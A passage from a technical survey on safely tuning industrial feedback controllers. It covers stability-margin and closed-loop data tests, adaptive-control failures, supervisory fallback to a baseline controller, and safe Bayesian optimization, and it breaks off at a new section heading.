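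If the present controller C₁ keeps the loop stable and the gap from C₁ to C₂ is smaller than the present margin, C₂ keeps the loop stable too. Dividing the top and bottom of the margin formula by |G| shows that the margin is also a gap, between the present controller and −1/G, the controller value that would put the loop at the edge of instability at a given frequency. A new controller that is closer than this to the present one cannot have reached the edge at any frequency.

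At k = 0.4 the artificial plant has a margin of about 0.55 and a criterion slope of −1.29. If the engineers follow the plain gradient, without the Gauss-Newton rescaling, the result depends on the step size as follows:

| Step size | New k | Gap from k = 0.4 | Result of the test | Actual loop | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.04 | 0.41 | **Pass** | Stable | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1.69 | 0.61 | Fail | Stable | 0.64 |
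| 2.7 | 3.88 | 0.81 | Fail | **Unstable** | Infinite |

The test gives the correct result for the first and third controllers but is too strict for the second. The margin of 0.55 is the gap between 0.4 and the lower limit of stability, −0.2. Because the test ignores direction, it also rejects an equally large move upward, even though the upper limit is far away at 3.8. From k = 0.4, only gains between −0.2 and 1.42 pass.

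Being too strict does little harm here, because the controller that passes scores almost as well as the stable one that fails. The engineers can also measure again after the first move. At k = 1.04 the margin is 0.49 and the gap to 1.69 is only 0.23, so the controller that failed now passes. Bittanti, Campi and Garatti (2005), in *Introducing robustness in iterative control*, compare this step-by-step approach to nearing a cliff edge in the dark with a few matches. A walker who lights them one at a time, taking a short step after each, can get closer to the edge than one who lights them all at once.

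The slides also give a lower limit for the new margin:

$$\arcsin b(G,C_2)\;\ge\;\arcsin b(G,C_1)-\arcsin\delta(C_1,C_2)$$

For the move to 1.04, this guarantees a margin of at least 0.15, well below the actual 0.49. Measuring the new margin is better than relying on this limit for several rounds.

Both formulas depend on the units the engineers use for inputs and outputs. If they expressed the output in units twice as large, the gains 0.4 and 1.69 would become 0.8 and 3.38. The margin would be 0.69 and the gap 0.57, so the controller that failed would pass, even though nothing physical had changed. The guarantee is valid in either set of units, but engineers have to scale their signals sensibly for it to be of much use.

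Scaling doesn't remove every source of excess caution. Boeren, Lanzon and Oomen (2020), in *Iterative Identification and Control Using Non-normalized Coprime Factors*, note that in lightly damped structures, which ring for a long time after a push, a small uncertainty about the resonance can produce a large gap. They developed a less conservative procedure for the moving stage of a chip-making machine.

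The margin depends on the plant, so the engineers have to estimate it. They can feed broadband noise into the running loop and measure the amplification in many narrow frequency bands. The largest amplification gives the smallest margin. The estimate has random error and can miss a sharp peak between two bands. If the engineers had estimated a margin of 0.62 on the artificial plant, the controller with k = 1.69 would have passed. That mistake would have been harmless, but an equal error near the edge of stability could cause an unstable controller to pass, so they need to leave some distance between the gap and the estimated margin.

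De Bruyne and Kammer (1999), in *Iterative feedback tuning with guaranteed stability*, added a stability guarantee to IFT by fitting a model to the data. Huusom and colleagues also check stability with their rough plant model, but such a check shows only that the controller stabilizes the model, and the plant may differ. The test in *Stability assessment for cautious iterative controller tuning* (Kammer, 2004) uses information from the current stable loop instead of a plant model, and every controller that passes is guaranteed to stabilize the actual plant. The journal version (Kammer, 2005) lists the gap metric and a generalized stability margin among its subjects.

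The gap is useful because engineers can compare it with a measured margin. Developers of language-model agents can also limit the distance between an old policy and a new one, but they have no such margin to compare it with.

### Tests on data from the current loop

IFT makes small changes to the controller from short experiments. In *Checking if controllers are stabilizing using closed-loop data*, Lanzon, Lecchini and colleagues (2006) observed that confirming such a change was safe could take more data than finding it, because existing tests relied on the full behavior of the current loop. Their test needs less data for smaller changes.

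Suppose the engineers add a test signal r to the input while the old controller C₁ runs, so that u = r − C₁y. From the recording they calculate

$$z = u + C_2\,y$$

This is the test signal that would have produced exactly the same recording if the new controller C₂ had been in the loop. They can calculate it without ever connecting C₂. For constant gains the relation between r and z is

$$T=\frac{1+GC_2}{1+GC_1}$$

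The denominator has no zeros in the unstable region, because the current loop is stable. The numerator is zero wherever the new loop has a mode, so the new loop is stable if T has no zeros in the unstable region. Each unstable zero adds a net change of 180 degrees to the phase of T between the lowest frequency and the highest. The new controller therefore stabilizes the plant exactly when T is nonzero at every frequency and its phase has no net change. For controllers with internal dynamics, Lanzon and colleagues first split each controller into stable factors, but the principle is the same.

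On the artificial plant with k = 1.69, T is 3.15 at the lowest frequency and 0.62 at the highest. The signs agree, so the controller passes. With k = 3.88, T is 6.8 at the lowest frequency and −0.02 at the highest, a phase change of 180 degrees, so the controller fails. The phase test classifies all three controllers in the table correctly. With perfect data, it passes every controller that stabilizes the plant and no others, whereas tests that use only magnitudes must reject some stabilizing controllers.

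A smaller change of controller requires less data because T is 1 plus a term roughly proportional to the change. Above the frequency where that term drops below 1 in size and stays there, T cannot make another half-turn, so the engineers can stop measuring. On the artificial plant, the move to k = 1.04 requires measuring only the lowest 4% of the frequency range, the move to 1.69 requires the lowest 22%, and the move to 3.88 requires the whole range.

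If the extra term is below 1 at every frequency, there is no need to measure the phase. This is a *small-gain* condition, and van Heusden and colleagues build one into the tuning calculation, so the computer looks for the best controller among those that satisfy it. Starting from k = 0.4, the condition would allow gains between −0.2 and 1.0, a narrower range than the gap test allows. Their method needs a single experiment, but the guarantee holds only as the amount of data grows without limit. With finite, noisy data, the estimate can be below 1 when the true value is above 1.

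Lanzon and colleagues also offer a cruder test that needs only a step in the test signal. The engineers wait for z to settle. If its final value is zero or has the wrong sign, the new controller would destabilize the plant, but a correct sign does not prove that the plant would be stable. On the artificial plant, this test rules out every gain below −0.2, where the controller reinforces slow errors. It does not rule out k = 3.88, where the controller overcorrects and the output alternates. In a simulation with two inputs and two outputs, the test correctly ruled out a controller that would have given the loop three unstable modes.

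In their single-loop simulation the step test was inconclusive, so they measured the phase up to 1.27 radians per second, where it was −51 degrees. The test rounds this to the nearest multiple of 180 degrees, which is zero, so the controller correctly passed. Changing the result would have taken an error of more than 38 degrees, so the test can tolerate a good deal of noise.

The weak point of this approach is the choice of the frequency at which to stop. The engineers base it on a rough idea of how fast the loop responds, and an unsuspected resonance above that frequency could invalidate the result. Dehghani, Lecchini-Visintini and colleagues later extended the approach to noisy frequency measurements and to plants with several inputs and outputs in *Validating Controllers for Internal Stability Utilizing Closed-Loop Data*. *Data-driven controller validation* (2009) lets the user decide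 how to handle the remaining uncertainty. Its test has two adjustable settings, and making the test more reliable also makes it reject more good controllers.

### Screening against many plausible plants

Another approach is to generate many models that fit the recordings and test the new controller on each one. Bittanti and colleagues did this in 2005 for a simulated machine with three pulleys joined by elastic belts. They designed a fast controller for a simple model of the machine, then slowed it down until the estimated probability of instability across a family of much more detailed models was at most 5%.

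To estimate that probability, they drew 7,392 models at random. This number depends on the accuracy they wanted and the number of candidate controllers, not on how many parameters each model has. The estimate could be off by three percentage points, so they accepted a controller only if at most 2% of the sampled models were unstable. The first controller was very slow. As later rounds narrowed the range of plausible models, the loop became faster and stayed stable.

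Gevers argues that a 99% probability of stability is just as acceptable as a "guarantee" that rests on error bounds nobody can verify. This seems right, but the probability also rests on assumptions. Bittanti and colleagues warn that if the plant has hardly moved during the experiments, the calculated uncertainty can be very small even when the true plant is far from every sampled model. This is most likely in the early rounds, when the controller is cautious and the recordings contain little information.

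Guerrero, González and Rojas (2026), in *UQ-ACE*, apply the idea to a search for the smallest change of settings that brings a failing controller up to specification. Their example is a simulated industrial compressor under a PID controller with four settings. To pass, the controller had to follow a step in the desired pressure with at most 25% overshoot and settle within 80 seconds, among other requirements. Before each trial the method works in four steps:

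1. Fit equations for the plant to all recordings so far, preferring equations with few terms.
2. Draw 1,000 versions of these equations, in proportion to how plausible the data make them.
3. Simplify each version to a linear one around the operating point, connect the candidate controller to it on the computer, and check that the loop is stable with some room to spare.
4. Try the candidate on the plant only if at least 97% of the versions pass.

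They started from three different controllers, with 100 runs each. These are the averages when the method could observe the full state of the compressor:

| | With the screen | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable trials per run | 0 | 0.22 to 0.42 |
| Trials per run | 19 to 21 | 30 to 34 |
| Runs that found a good controller | 98 to 100% | 95 to 97% |

The screen removed the unstable trials and reduced the number of experiments by about a third. In a second set of simulations, which used a model based only on past inputs and the measured output, there were no unstable trials with or without the screen, and the screen saved at most two trials per run.

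In the first case, the screen rejected about eight candidates per run, while the unscreened search tried fewer than one unstable controller in every two runs, so most of the rejected candidates were probably stable. Rejecting stable candidates is reasonable when a trial takes far more resources than a calculation.

The 97% threshold is less strict than it sounds, because it applies to each candidate separately. If 20 candidates each had exactly a 97% chance of being stable, independently of one another, at least one would be unstable in 46% of runs. Guerrero and colleagues had no unstable candidates in about 6,000 screened trials, so most of the candidates they accepted must have been well above the threshold. The calculated probability of stability also depends on assumptions made before seeing any data. For one controller, two standard ways of expressing a preference for simple equations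 gave probabilities of 0.60 and 0.23 from the same recordings. Both lead to rejection, but a difference that large near the threshold would change the decision.

Safe Bayesian optimization, a related family of methods, searches only settings it predicts to be safe with high probability. The compressor screen instead tests stability directly on models of the plant.

### When small steps are enough

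In *linear-quadratic* control, a well-understood setting, small steps can keep the loop stable without a separate test. The plant is linear, the controller multiplies each state variable by a gain, and the criterion sums the squared states and inputs over unlimited time. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* relies on this criterion growing without bound as the controller approaches the edge of stability.

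The artificial plant behaves the same way. Its criterion is 1.00 at k = 0.4, about 12 at k = 3.7 and about 122 at k = 3.79. Suppose the engineers start from a stable loop, know the exact gradient, and take steps small enough that each one lowers the criterion without crossing the stability limit. The criterion then never exceeds its starting value, so the controller stays out of the region where the criterion becomes infinite, and every controller along the way stabilizes the plant.

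The largest safe step size depends on the starting point. From k = 0.4, any step size up to about 1.7 lowers the criterion, but a step size of 2.7 jumps over the barrier to k = 3.88. Near the edge, the criterion curves so sharply that only very short steps are safe, so the linear-quadratic theorem requires smaller steps when the starting criterion is higher. The theorem also assumes a stabilizing initial controller, which a running plant already has.

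When the learner has to estimate the gradient from noisy trials, the theorem guarantees success only with a probability above 1 − e^(−d), where d is the number of state variables. For three variables, that bound is about 95%. The learner makes this estimate by running randomly shifted controllers, so those have to be stable too. IFT avoids that risk, but its estimated gradient can still point toward the edge of the stable region.

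Two other obstacles arise on a plant like Solvay's column. First, the PID controller measures one temperature rather than the full state, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. Second, a five-hour recording always yields a finite criterion, even from a loop that is slowly becoming unstable. The barrier exists in the ideal criterion, which covers unlimited time and assumes starting conditions that set every part of the plant in motion. Hjalmarsson and colleagues warn that if the starting conditions don't do this, the measured criterion can stay low for an unstable loop.

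Engineers can build a barrier into the criterion themselves. Van der Velden, Oomen and Heertjes added a penalty for violating robustness constraints to the IFT criterion, and estimated the penalty's gradient along with the usual one. On an industrial wafer scanner, which prints circuits on silicon, they improved performance while keeping the required robustness.

### When the plant is not linear

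The margin, the gap and the phase test all assume a linear plant that doesn't change over time. For the motor with backlash, a linear test that ignored the backlash could have passed the first controller, which oscillated endlessly. Test data from the real motor would have included some effect of the backlash, but how much depends on the size of the movements. A small test signal may hardly take up the play in the pulleys, and the motor may respond quite differently to a larger one.

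The compressor screen can fit nonlinear equations to the plant, but it linearizes them before checking stability. A pass therefore applies only to small deviations from the operating point, and the same controller might still lose control after a large disturbance. *Policy Gradient Converges to the Globally Optimal Policy for Nearly Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2023) extends the linear-quadratic argument to nearly linear plants.

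Actuator limits are another common nonlinearity. The motor's input could not exceed 10 volts in either direction, and Hjalmarsson and colleagues chose conditions in which it rarely reached that limit. Once an actuator is at its limit, a larger controller output produces no additional correction, so a stability test based on normal operation no longer describes the loop.

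## Watching the trial, stopping and going back

A controller can pass a stability test and still do badly on the plant. A valve may stick, the test data may have contained too little information, or the plant may have changed since. So someone has to watch the trial, know the signs of trouble, and have a working controller to go back to. Much of what engineers know about this comes from adaptive control, in which a controller continuously changes its own settings while it runs. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, reviews several ways adaptive control failed, mostly through unexpected instability, and concludes that some practitioners were right to distrust it.

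### Changing settings faster than the plant responds

The MIT rule, an early adaptive method, continuously adjusts a controller setting in proportion to the current error times the setting's estimated effect on the output. It sometimes worked, but its failures were unpredictable. Anderson attributes them to adjusting settings as fast as the plant responds. Because the plant takes time to respond, the current error partly reflects earlier settings, and the rule keeps correcting after it has corrected enough.

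A small example shows how unpredictable this can look. An engineer wants the output y to equal a reference r, and multiplies r by an adjustable gain θ whose correct value is 1:

$$y(t+1)=0.9\,y(t)+0.1\,\theta(t)\,r,\qquad \theta(t+1)=\theta(t)-\gamma\,r\,\big(y(t)-r\big)$$

This plant is stable at any fixed value of θ, but with adaptation running it is stable only if γr² is below 1. A rate of γ = 0.5 is therefore stable at r = 1, although the swings shrink by only about 2.5% per step. Raising r to 2 without changing anything else makes them grow by about 5% per step. Avoiding oscillation altogether requires γr² to be no more than 0.025, a fortieth of the stability limit. When γr² is 0.01, the gain adapts about eight times more slowly than the plant responds.

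The usual remedy is this *separation of time scales*, in which learning is kept much slower than the plant. IFT achieves it by working in batches. Solvay's PID settings stayed fixed during each experiment, so an oscillation between the learning rule and the plant could not start within one. It could still develop from one experiment to the next if each update changed the settings too much, but the engineers would have hours to notice.

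Anderson also discusses theorems that guarantee bounded signals without limiting how large they may be. The artificial plant from the earlier sections is stable at k = 3.79, so its signals count as bounded, but the typical deviation is about 10, compared with 1.4 at k = 0.4. If a deviation of 5 damages the equipment, such a guarantee doesn't prevent the damage. Engineers have to set limits on the actual temperatures, pressures and forces during a trial, in addition to proving stability.

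### Calm periods that teach the wrong thing

*Bursting* is harder to catch. An adaptive loop may run well for a week and then break into oscillation. Anderson explains that the quiet week supplied no useful information about the plant, so the settings could drift without visibly affecting the output until the loop became unstable.

Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, reduces this to a plant with one unknown coefficient and a constant offset a that the controller's model leaves out:

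$$y(t+1)=1.5\,y(t)+a+u(t),\qquad u(t)=-\hat\theta(t)\,y(t)+1$$

The controller's target output is 1, and it keeps adjusting θ̂, its estimate of a coefficient whose true value is 1.5, to predict the next output better. While the output stays at 1, an offset of a has exactly the same effect as a coefficient that is larger by a. The estimate therefore settles at 1.5 + a, which is wrong even though the output is on target and the predictions are perfect.

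The error matters as soon as something disturbs the plant. If the estimate is held there, each step multiplies a deviation by 1.5 − θ̂, or −a, and the loop becomes unstable when this factor reaches −1. If the estimate keeps adapting, with Åström's values for the learning rule, the resting point is stable up to an offset of about 0.95. At 0.98, small deviations change sign at every step and grow by about 2.6%, so a deviation takes roughly 90 steps to become ten times larger. An operator would see almost nothing for a long time and then a violent swing. Large swings let the estimator separate the offset from the coefficient. The estimate then drops, the loop calms down, and the drift begins again.

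Noise can also produce bursts. Adaptation carries measurement noise into the settings, so the loop's coefficients vary randomly. In the simplest version Åström analyzes, the output has occasional excursions far larger than ordinary noise would produce. If the coefficients vary strongly enough, the output's variance is infinite and a criterion built from squared errors is useless, even though the loop would be stable at the average coefficient.

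Rohrs's thesis, *Adaptive Control in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982), took the most pessimistic view. It examined a wide class of adaptive algorithms on plants with fast dynamics missing from the model, and concluded that engineers could not use any of the algorithms with confidence. Sine waves in the reference at certain frequencies, or small persistent disturbances of any frequency in the output, drove the loop gain up until the unmodeled dynamics made the loop unstable. One simulated disturbance was a sine wave of amplitude 0.00000559, against a reference of 0.3. The failures were real, but Anderson treats Rohrs's example as one of several that have explanations and remedies, which seems the fairer conclusion.

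Updating the settings in batches removes part of this problem, because noise can then change them only once per round, when an engineer can look at the proposed change. But a calm recording still contains little information, however often the computer processes it. *Supervision of adaptive control algorithms* (2000) describes industrial adaptive controllers that adapt only when the signals vary enough to be informative. It also proposes pausing adaptation during the first phase of the response to a load disturbance, when a signal reaches its limit, and when nonlinearities cause oscillation. An engineer using IFT can apply the same rules by discarding a recording and repeating the run.

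Working in batches also has a cost. A bad controller stays in the loop for the whole experiment unless somebody interrupts it.

### Recognizing an oscillation and its cause

The criterion takes five hours to compute on the column, which is too late to protect the plant during a trial. *Disturbance Supervision in Feedback Loops* (Hägglund, 1992) presents an alarm that works while the loop runs and needs no tuning by the operator. It adds up the absolute error between one crossing of the setpoint and the next. During good control the error is small and crossings are frequent, so the sums stay small. A sum above a set limit counts as one detection, and the alarm goes off after about ten detections within a supervision period.

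The limit corresponds to a 1% peak-to-peak swing at the plant's *ultimate frequency*, where the plant delays a sine wave by half a cycle. Oscillations near this frequency are the most troublesome because they are too fast for the controller to correct and too slow for the plant to smooth out. Feedback can amplify them. The supervision period is 50 cycles at that frequency, so the alarm also detects oscillations up to ten times slower.

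Ten half-swings is a long wait if the loop is unstable. If each were 20% larger than the one before, the tenth would be about five times the size of the first. The alarm suits persistent moderate oscillation, but the engineers need a separate hard limit for fast failures.

Operators also can't tell from an alarm alone whether the new controller is to blame. Hägglund describes a flow loop in a paper mill that kept oscillating because its valve stuck and then jumped. After engineers retuned the controller, the loop settled much faster but still oscillated, with a period of about 12 seconds. People often mistake this for bad tuning and weaken the controller, which slows the oscillation without curing it. In Hägglund's diagnosis, the operator first switches the controller to manual so that it no longer reacts to the measurement. If the oscillation stops, the operator makes small changes to the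 valve signal and checks whether the flow follows.

| What the operator sees | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillation stops in manual, and the valve follows small changes | Poor tuning | Return to the old settings |
| Oscillation stops in manual, and the valve does not follow small changes | Friction | Repair the valve |
| Oscillation continues in manual | Disturbance from elsewhere | Find the source and repeat the run |
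| Long calm with drifting settings, then sudden large swings | Bursting | Stop adapting and restore earlier settings |

Friction often produces a measurement close to a square wave and a control signal close to a triangular one. This pattern helps identify friction where operators cannot switch the loop to manual. Solvay would not have allowed that switch as a test on its critical loops, at least not as a routine part of tuning.

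### When more tuning makes things worse

No alarm will detect a controller that is stable, quiet and slightly worse than the one before. The throttle-valve experiments by Martínez-Jiménez and colleagues show how a tuning run can drift towards such a controller. They used two real valves and simulated copies, or *digital twins*, of ten valves.

Friction lets a valve rest at the same angle under a range of motor forces. The two experiments in an IFT round can therefore start at the same angle while the controller holds different amounts of accumulated error. On one real valve the difference averaged 17.5 units on the motor's 255-unit scale. During the test run it acts like an unrecorded push, and adds an error to the gradient:

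$$\hat g-\nabla J=\frac{d}{c}\,b$$

Here d is the size of the push, c scales the test signal, and b depends on the controller, the valve and the first experiment. Shrinking the test signal, the usual way to disturb a plant less, makes this error larger. Averaging over more runs does not remove the error if the valve tends to stick on the same side.

On the twins, the researchers compared the IFT gradient with the true one at 100 combinations of the two settings. In the better half of these, the estimated direction would have lowered the criterion only 69% of the time, ranging from 54% to 80% across valves. The wrong directions clustered around the hand-tuned controller, which is where an engineer would start. Removing friction from the simulation raised the figure to 93%, with nine of the ten twins at 100%. Halving the test signal lowered it to 60%, because the valve stuck more often. A signal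 five times larger pushed the valve into its limits and gave 63%.

Tuning runs on the twins achieved about half the possible improvement within 10 to 15 rounds and then stalled. After 40 rounds, 19% to 46% of the runs had a higher criterion than at the start, even without measurement noise.

One safeguard is to reject any step that raises the measured criterion. On the twins, this prevented the bad endings but also stopped nearly all progress, because the variation in friction also affects the measurements. The typical run then closed at most 16% of the gap to the best controller. Likewise, on Solvay's column, an automatic rule would have rejected a change that was probably good, because of the abnormal disturbance after the first update.

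On the real valves, the researchers compared Gauss-Newton steps with Adam, a standard update rule in machine learning. Adam scales each setting's step by the size of its recent gradients, and it has momentum, so a direction that persists over several rounds builds up. Each tuning run had 20 rounds. The table gives the typical tracking error, in degrees, in a separate validation test:

| Valve | Controller | Real valve | Twin |
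|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hand-tuned | 7.26 | 7.78 |
| A | Gauss-Newton, end | 6.82 | 7.65 |
| A | Adam, end | **6.73** | 7.56 |
| B | Hand-tuned | 7.25 | 12.57 |
| B | Gauss-Newton, end | **6.71** | 7.27 |
| B | Adam, best along the way | 6.72 | 7.00 |
| B | Adam, end | 7.46 | **6.68** |

Adam did slightly better on valve A, but on valve B, which has the same part number, it ended worse than the hand-tuned controller in both runs. On valve A, the part of the gradient for one setting was mostly noise, and Adam's momentum picked out the weak trend in it. On valve B, that part was small but consistent, and it pointed the wrong way. Gauss-Newton rightly gave it little weight, but Adam scaled it up to match the other part.

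The twin of valve B ranked the tuned controllers in the reverse of their order on the real valve, with the Adam end point first. It also predicted an oscillation under the hand-tuned controller that the real valve didn't have. Anyone who had used that twin to choose the update rule would have chosen the harmful one. With two valves and two or three runs per method, the study is too small to estimate how often this happens, but it shows that a simulator can reproduce a fault in general and still be wrong about a particular machine.

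The researchers detected the drift with a validation test, running the current controller every second round for 20 seconds on a fixed pattern of steps between 15° and 65°. The tuning criterion varied between 21 and 31 on valve A and was not a useful measure of progress, while the validation error was repeatable to within 0.02° to 0.08°. Martínez-Jiménez and colleagues call a stopping rule based on such a test indispensable. They did not use one in their own runs, but they note that on valve B it would have stopped Adam close to its best controller.

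The engineers would store the best controller so far and stop when later ones score worse by clearly more than the test's normal spread. On valve B, the gap between Adam's best and final controllers was 0.74°, about nine times the largest spread, so the engineers could have applied this rule without fine judgment. Running ten validation tests in 20 rounds increases measurement time by half. On a slow column this adds many hours, although the column can keep producing normally during them.

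The test has to cover the plant's normal range. On the twins, the tuning experiment moved the valves between 30° and 60°, and lowering its criterion did not generally reduce the error in a test from 15° to 65°. The test can also miss problems that matter to users, such as overshoot. Gauss-Newton's winning controller on valve B overshot far more than the hand-tuned one, and a rule based only on average error would have kept it.

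### Switching can itself cause trouble

Suppose a supervisor swaps the new controller for the old one at every alarm, then tries the new one again. Both may be stable, and the plant can still become unstable. Take a plant with two state variables that behaves as follows under its two controllers:

- controller A: $x_1(t+1)=0.5x_1(t)+2x_2(t)$ and $x_2(t+1)=0.5x_2(t)$;
- controller B: $x_1(t+1)=0.5x_1(t)$ and $x_2(t+1)=2x_1(t)+0.5x_2(t)$.

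Either controller on its own brings both variables to zero. But x₂ first pushes x₁ up under A, and x₁ pushes x₂ up under B. If the supervisor alternates at every step, the state grows about 4.5-fold per cycle. If it holds each controller for four steps, the state still grows by nearly 1% per cycle. If it holds each for five, the state shrinks to about 39% of its size each cycle. Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, explain the general pattern, in which frequent switching adds energy faster than the loop can absorb it.

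The remedy is to wait. Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, take an energy-like measure V of the state that shrinks at rate 2λ while any one controller is connected, and that can jump by a factor of at most μ at a switch. After time t and N switches,

$$V(t)\le \mu^{N}e^{-2\lambda t}\,V(0)$$

so the state dies away if the average time between switches is longer than ln μ/(2λ). Some switches may come sooner, provided the number in any period of length t stays below N₀ + t/τ, where τ is the required average and N₀ is a fixed allowance for short bursts of switching. Supervisors that compare several controllers can slow themselves down by switching only when another controller's recent performance is better by a set margin. Hespanha and Morse proved that this keeps the signals bounded in a linear plant with noise and disturbances, even if the switching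 never stops.

For trials on a running plant, requiring an average time between switches works better than requiring a fixed minimum. A fixed minimum keeps a failing controller connected until its time is up, and in a nonlinear plant the signals may grow without limit before then. With an average, the supervisor can return to the baseline at once and make up for it by delaying the next trial. IFT on the column changed settings only after hours of data, so switching was a minor concern there. It matters more when a computer decides whether to switch many times a second.

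### What it takes to return to the baseline

Restoring the old settings sounds trivial, and on a single PID loop it may be. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe why factories often avoid changes anyway. In one of their anecdotes, a line manager refused a proven process improvement because the last attempt to modify the control code had shut the process down. Their Simplex architecture makes replacing a controller reversible. It works in four stages:

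1. Start the new controller next to the old one.
2. Give it the live measurements, and monitor its output without using it.
3. Wait until that output settles or agrees with the old controller's.
4. Turn the old controller's output off and the new one's on.

If the switch fails, the system automatically goes back to the old controller. In a demonstration, audience members put bugs of their choice into the software balancing an inverted pendulum, but could not make it perform worse than the trusted controller. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies the scheme to a vapor-deposition process used to make semiconductors.

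Sha and colleagues allow the old controller to be deleted after the fourth stage. That is too early for a tuning trial, which has only just begun at that point, so the engineers need to keep the old controller and its internal state. If a PID controller's accumulated error is hours out of date when the controller is put back in control, the plant gets a jolt. *On Controller Initialization in multivariable Switching* reports that setting the incoming controller's state carefully can suppress most of the disturbance.

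The supervisor also needs a trigger, and the trigger has to fire while the baseline can still recover the plant. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, call the set of such states the *recoverable region*. It can be much smaller than the region where nothing has broken yet. Consider an unstable plant with a limited actuator and disturbances w of at most 0.2:

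$$y(t+1)=1.1\,y(t)+0.5\,u(t)+w(t),\qquad |u(t)|\le 1$$

Without disturbances, the baseline u = −0.4y recovers from any deviation below 5, beyond which full actuator force is too weak. Disturbances that always push outward reduce the limit to 3. The new controller may also push the wrong way for one more step before the supervisor acts, so a trigger based on y alone has to fire at about 2.1. An engineer who set it at 4, thinking of the limit of 5, could switch back to the baseline too late for it to recover.

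Early triggers reduce performance because they interrupt trials that would have gone well. Kloos and Majumdar accept this loss in *Supervisor Synthesis for Controller Upgrades*, where the supervisor returns to the old controller whenever the new one might take the system outside its safe states. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) describes the traditional Simplex scheme, in which the baseline controller keeps control permanently after such a switch. This is sensible for a trial because it prevents rapid switching between controllers and gives the engineers time to find out what happened before they try again.

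All of this depends on the baseline controller still working. Plants wear, and a controller that was safe last year may not suit the plant today. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement to prove the baseline safe in advance and relies on checks during operation instead. Before a trial on a plant like the column, engineers can also test the baseline on recent recordings, with the same closed-loop tests they use for a new controller.

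## Safe exploration methods for learned controllers

The stability tests that engineers run on a new controller suit a nearly linear plant and a controller with a short formula, but a model race car driven by a neural network meets neither condition. For such systems, machine-learning researchers have developed methods that limit harm using trial results or a learned model of the plant. Some methods restrict the controller settings a learner may try, others its individual actions, and others the policies it may run for a whole trial. Like IFT, nearly all start from something that already works.

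### Trying only settings that are probably safe

*Bayesian optimization* searches for good settings when each test takes a lot of time or money. After each test, a computer updates a statistical model of how the score depends on the settings, then uses the model to choose the next test. The model is usually a *Gaussian process*. For every untested setting a, it gives an estimated score μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a), which is small near settings already tested and large far from them. A function called the *kernel* determines how quickly the uncertainty grows with distance.

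The most informative test is often far from the present controller, so ordinary Bayesian optimization tends to try unstable controllers early on. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, prevents this with a safety limit. The engineers choose the lowest score they can accept, J_min, and supply at least one setting known to be safe. In the version that robotics researchers commonly use, each round goes as follows:

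1. Find the settings whose lower confidence bound meets the limit, meaning that μ(a) − βσ(a) ≥ J_min. The number β is the *confidence factor*.
2. Among these, mark the settings that could turn out to be the best, and those whose test could show that further settings are safe.
3. Test the marked setting with the largest uncertainty.
4. Update the model with the result.

In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) were the first to apply SafeOpt to a real robot. Their small drone had to move one meter, using a controller with one gain for the position error and one for the velocity. They considered 10,000 combinations of the two gains and deliberately included some that would certainly crash the drone. The starting gains were stable but performed poorly. They had to set the safety limit slightly below the score of these gains,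 because otherwise the algorithm could not have classified any neighboring settings as safe.

In 30 five-second tests, SafeOpt found gains that gave a fast, smooth response without trying any setting whose performance fell below the limit. It first tested gains close to the starting ones, then spread out to find how far the safe region extended, and finally concentrated on the best gains. Ordinary Bayesian optimization would have begun by setting both gains to 0.1, which makes the drone unstable.

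The safety limit applied to the score, so it protected the drone only from dangerous flights that also scored badly. Berkenkamp and colleagues argue that an unstable loop will normally score much worse if the test is long enough. That is reasonable for a drone but less so for a slow column, where a five-hour run may end before the instability appears. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to several safety limits, so engineers can also limit the largest deviation, for example.

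### Confidence bounds that do not hold

SafeOpt is proven never to test an unsafe setting, with a probability the user chooses. The proof requires a particular value for the confidence factor β, but the drone experiment used β = 2, and other implementations have used 3 or 4. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, point out that these choices void the guarantee. As far as they know, every earlier implementation relied on such a rule of thumb.

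Two standard deviations may sound cautious, since a normally distributed quantity falls further below its mean only about 2% of the time. But SafeOpt needs the bound to hold for every setting in every round at once. A factor that achieves this is

$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{2\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\det\!\left(I+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}K_t\right)\right)}$$

Here δ is the accepted probability of failure, R describes the size of the measurement noise, λ is the noise variance assumed in the model, and the matrix K_t contains the pairwise similarities between the tested settings. B is an upper bound on the *norm* of the true score function. The norm is larger for functions that vary strongly and rapidly.

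Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function with a norm of 10, accepting a failure probability of 1% whenever they used the formula:

| Confidence factor | Runs that tested an unsafe setting |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| From the formula, with the true norm of 10 | **0** |
| From the formula, with a wrong norm of 2.5 | 1,338 |

The formula explains the pattern because its first term is B, which puts the valid factor for this function above 10, more than five times the customary value. The experiment doesn't show how often SafeOpt would fail on real plants. The safety limit was only slightly below the function's average, so much of the range was probably unsafe. Results also varied widely between functions. In a separate check on 100 functions, a factor of 2 gave bounds that failed to contain the true function in 27% of cases on average, with a standard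 deviation of 39 percentage points, so the bounds must have held nearly always for some functions. The drone flights are therefore good evidence about that drone with those model settings, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

The first repair Fiedler and colleagues propose is to use the formula in the actual algorithm. This works if the engineers know B, the bound on the norm. But according to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), nobody can currently derive a reliable bound from the usual kinds of engineering knowledge. Guessing very high doesn't solve this, because the confidence intervals may become so wide that no new setting qualifies as safe.

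### A safety rule based on slope

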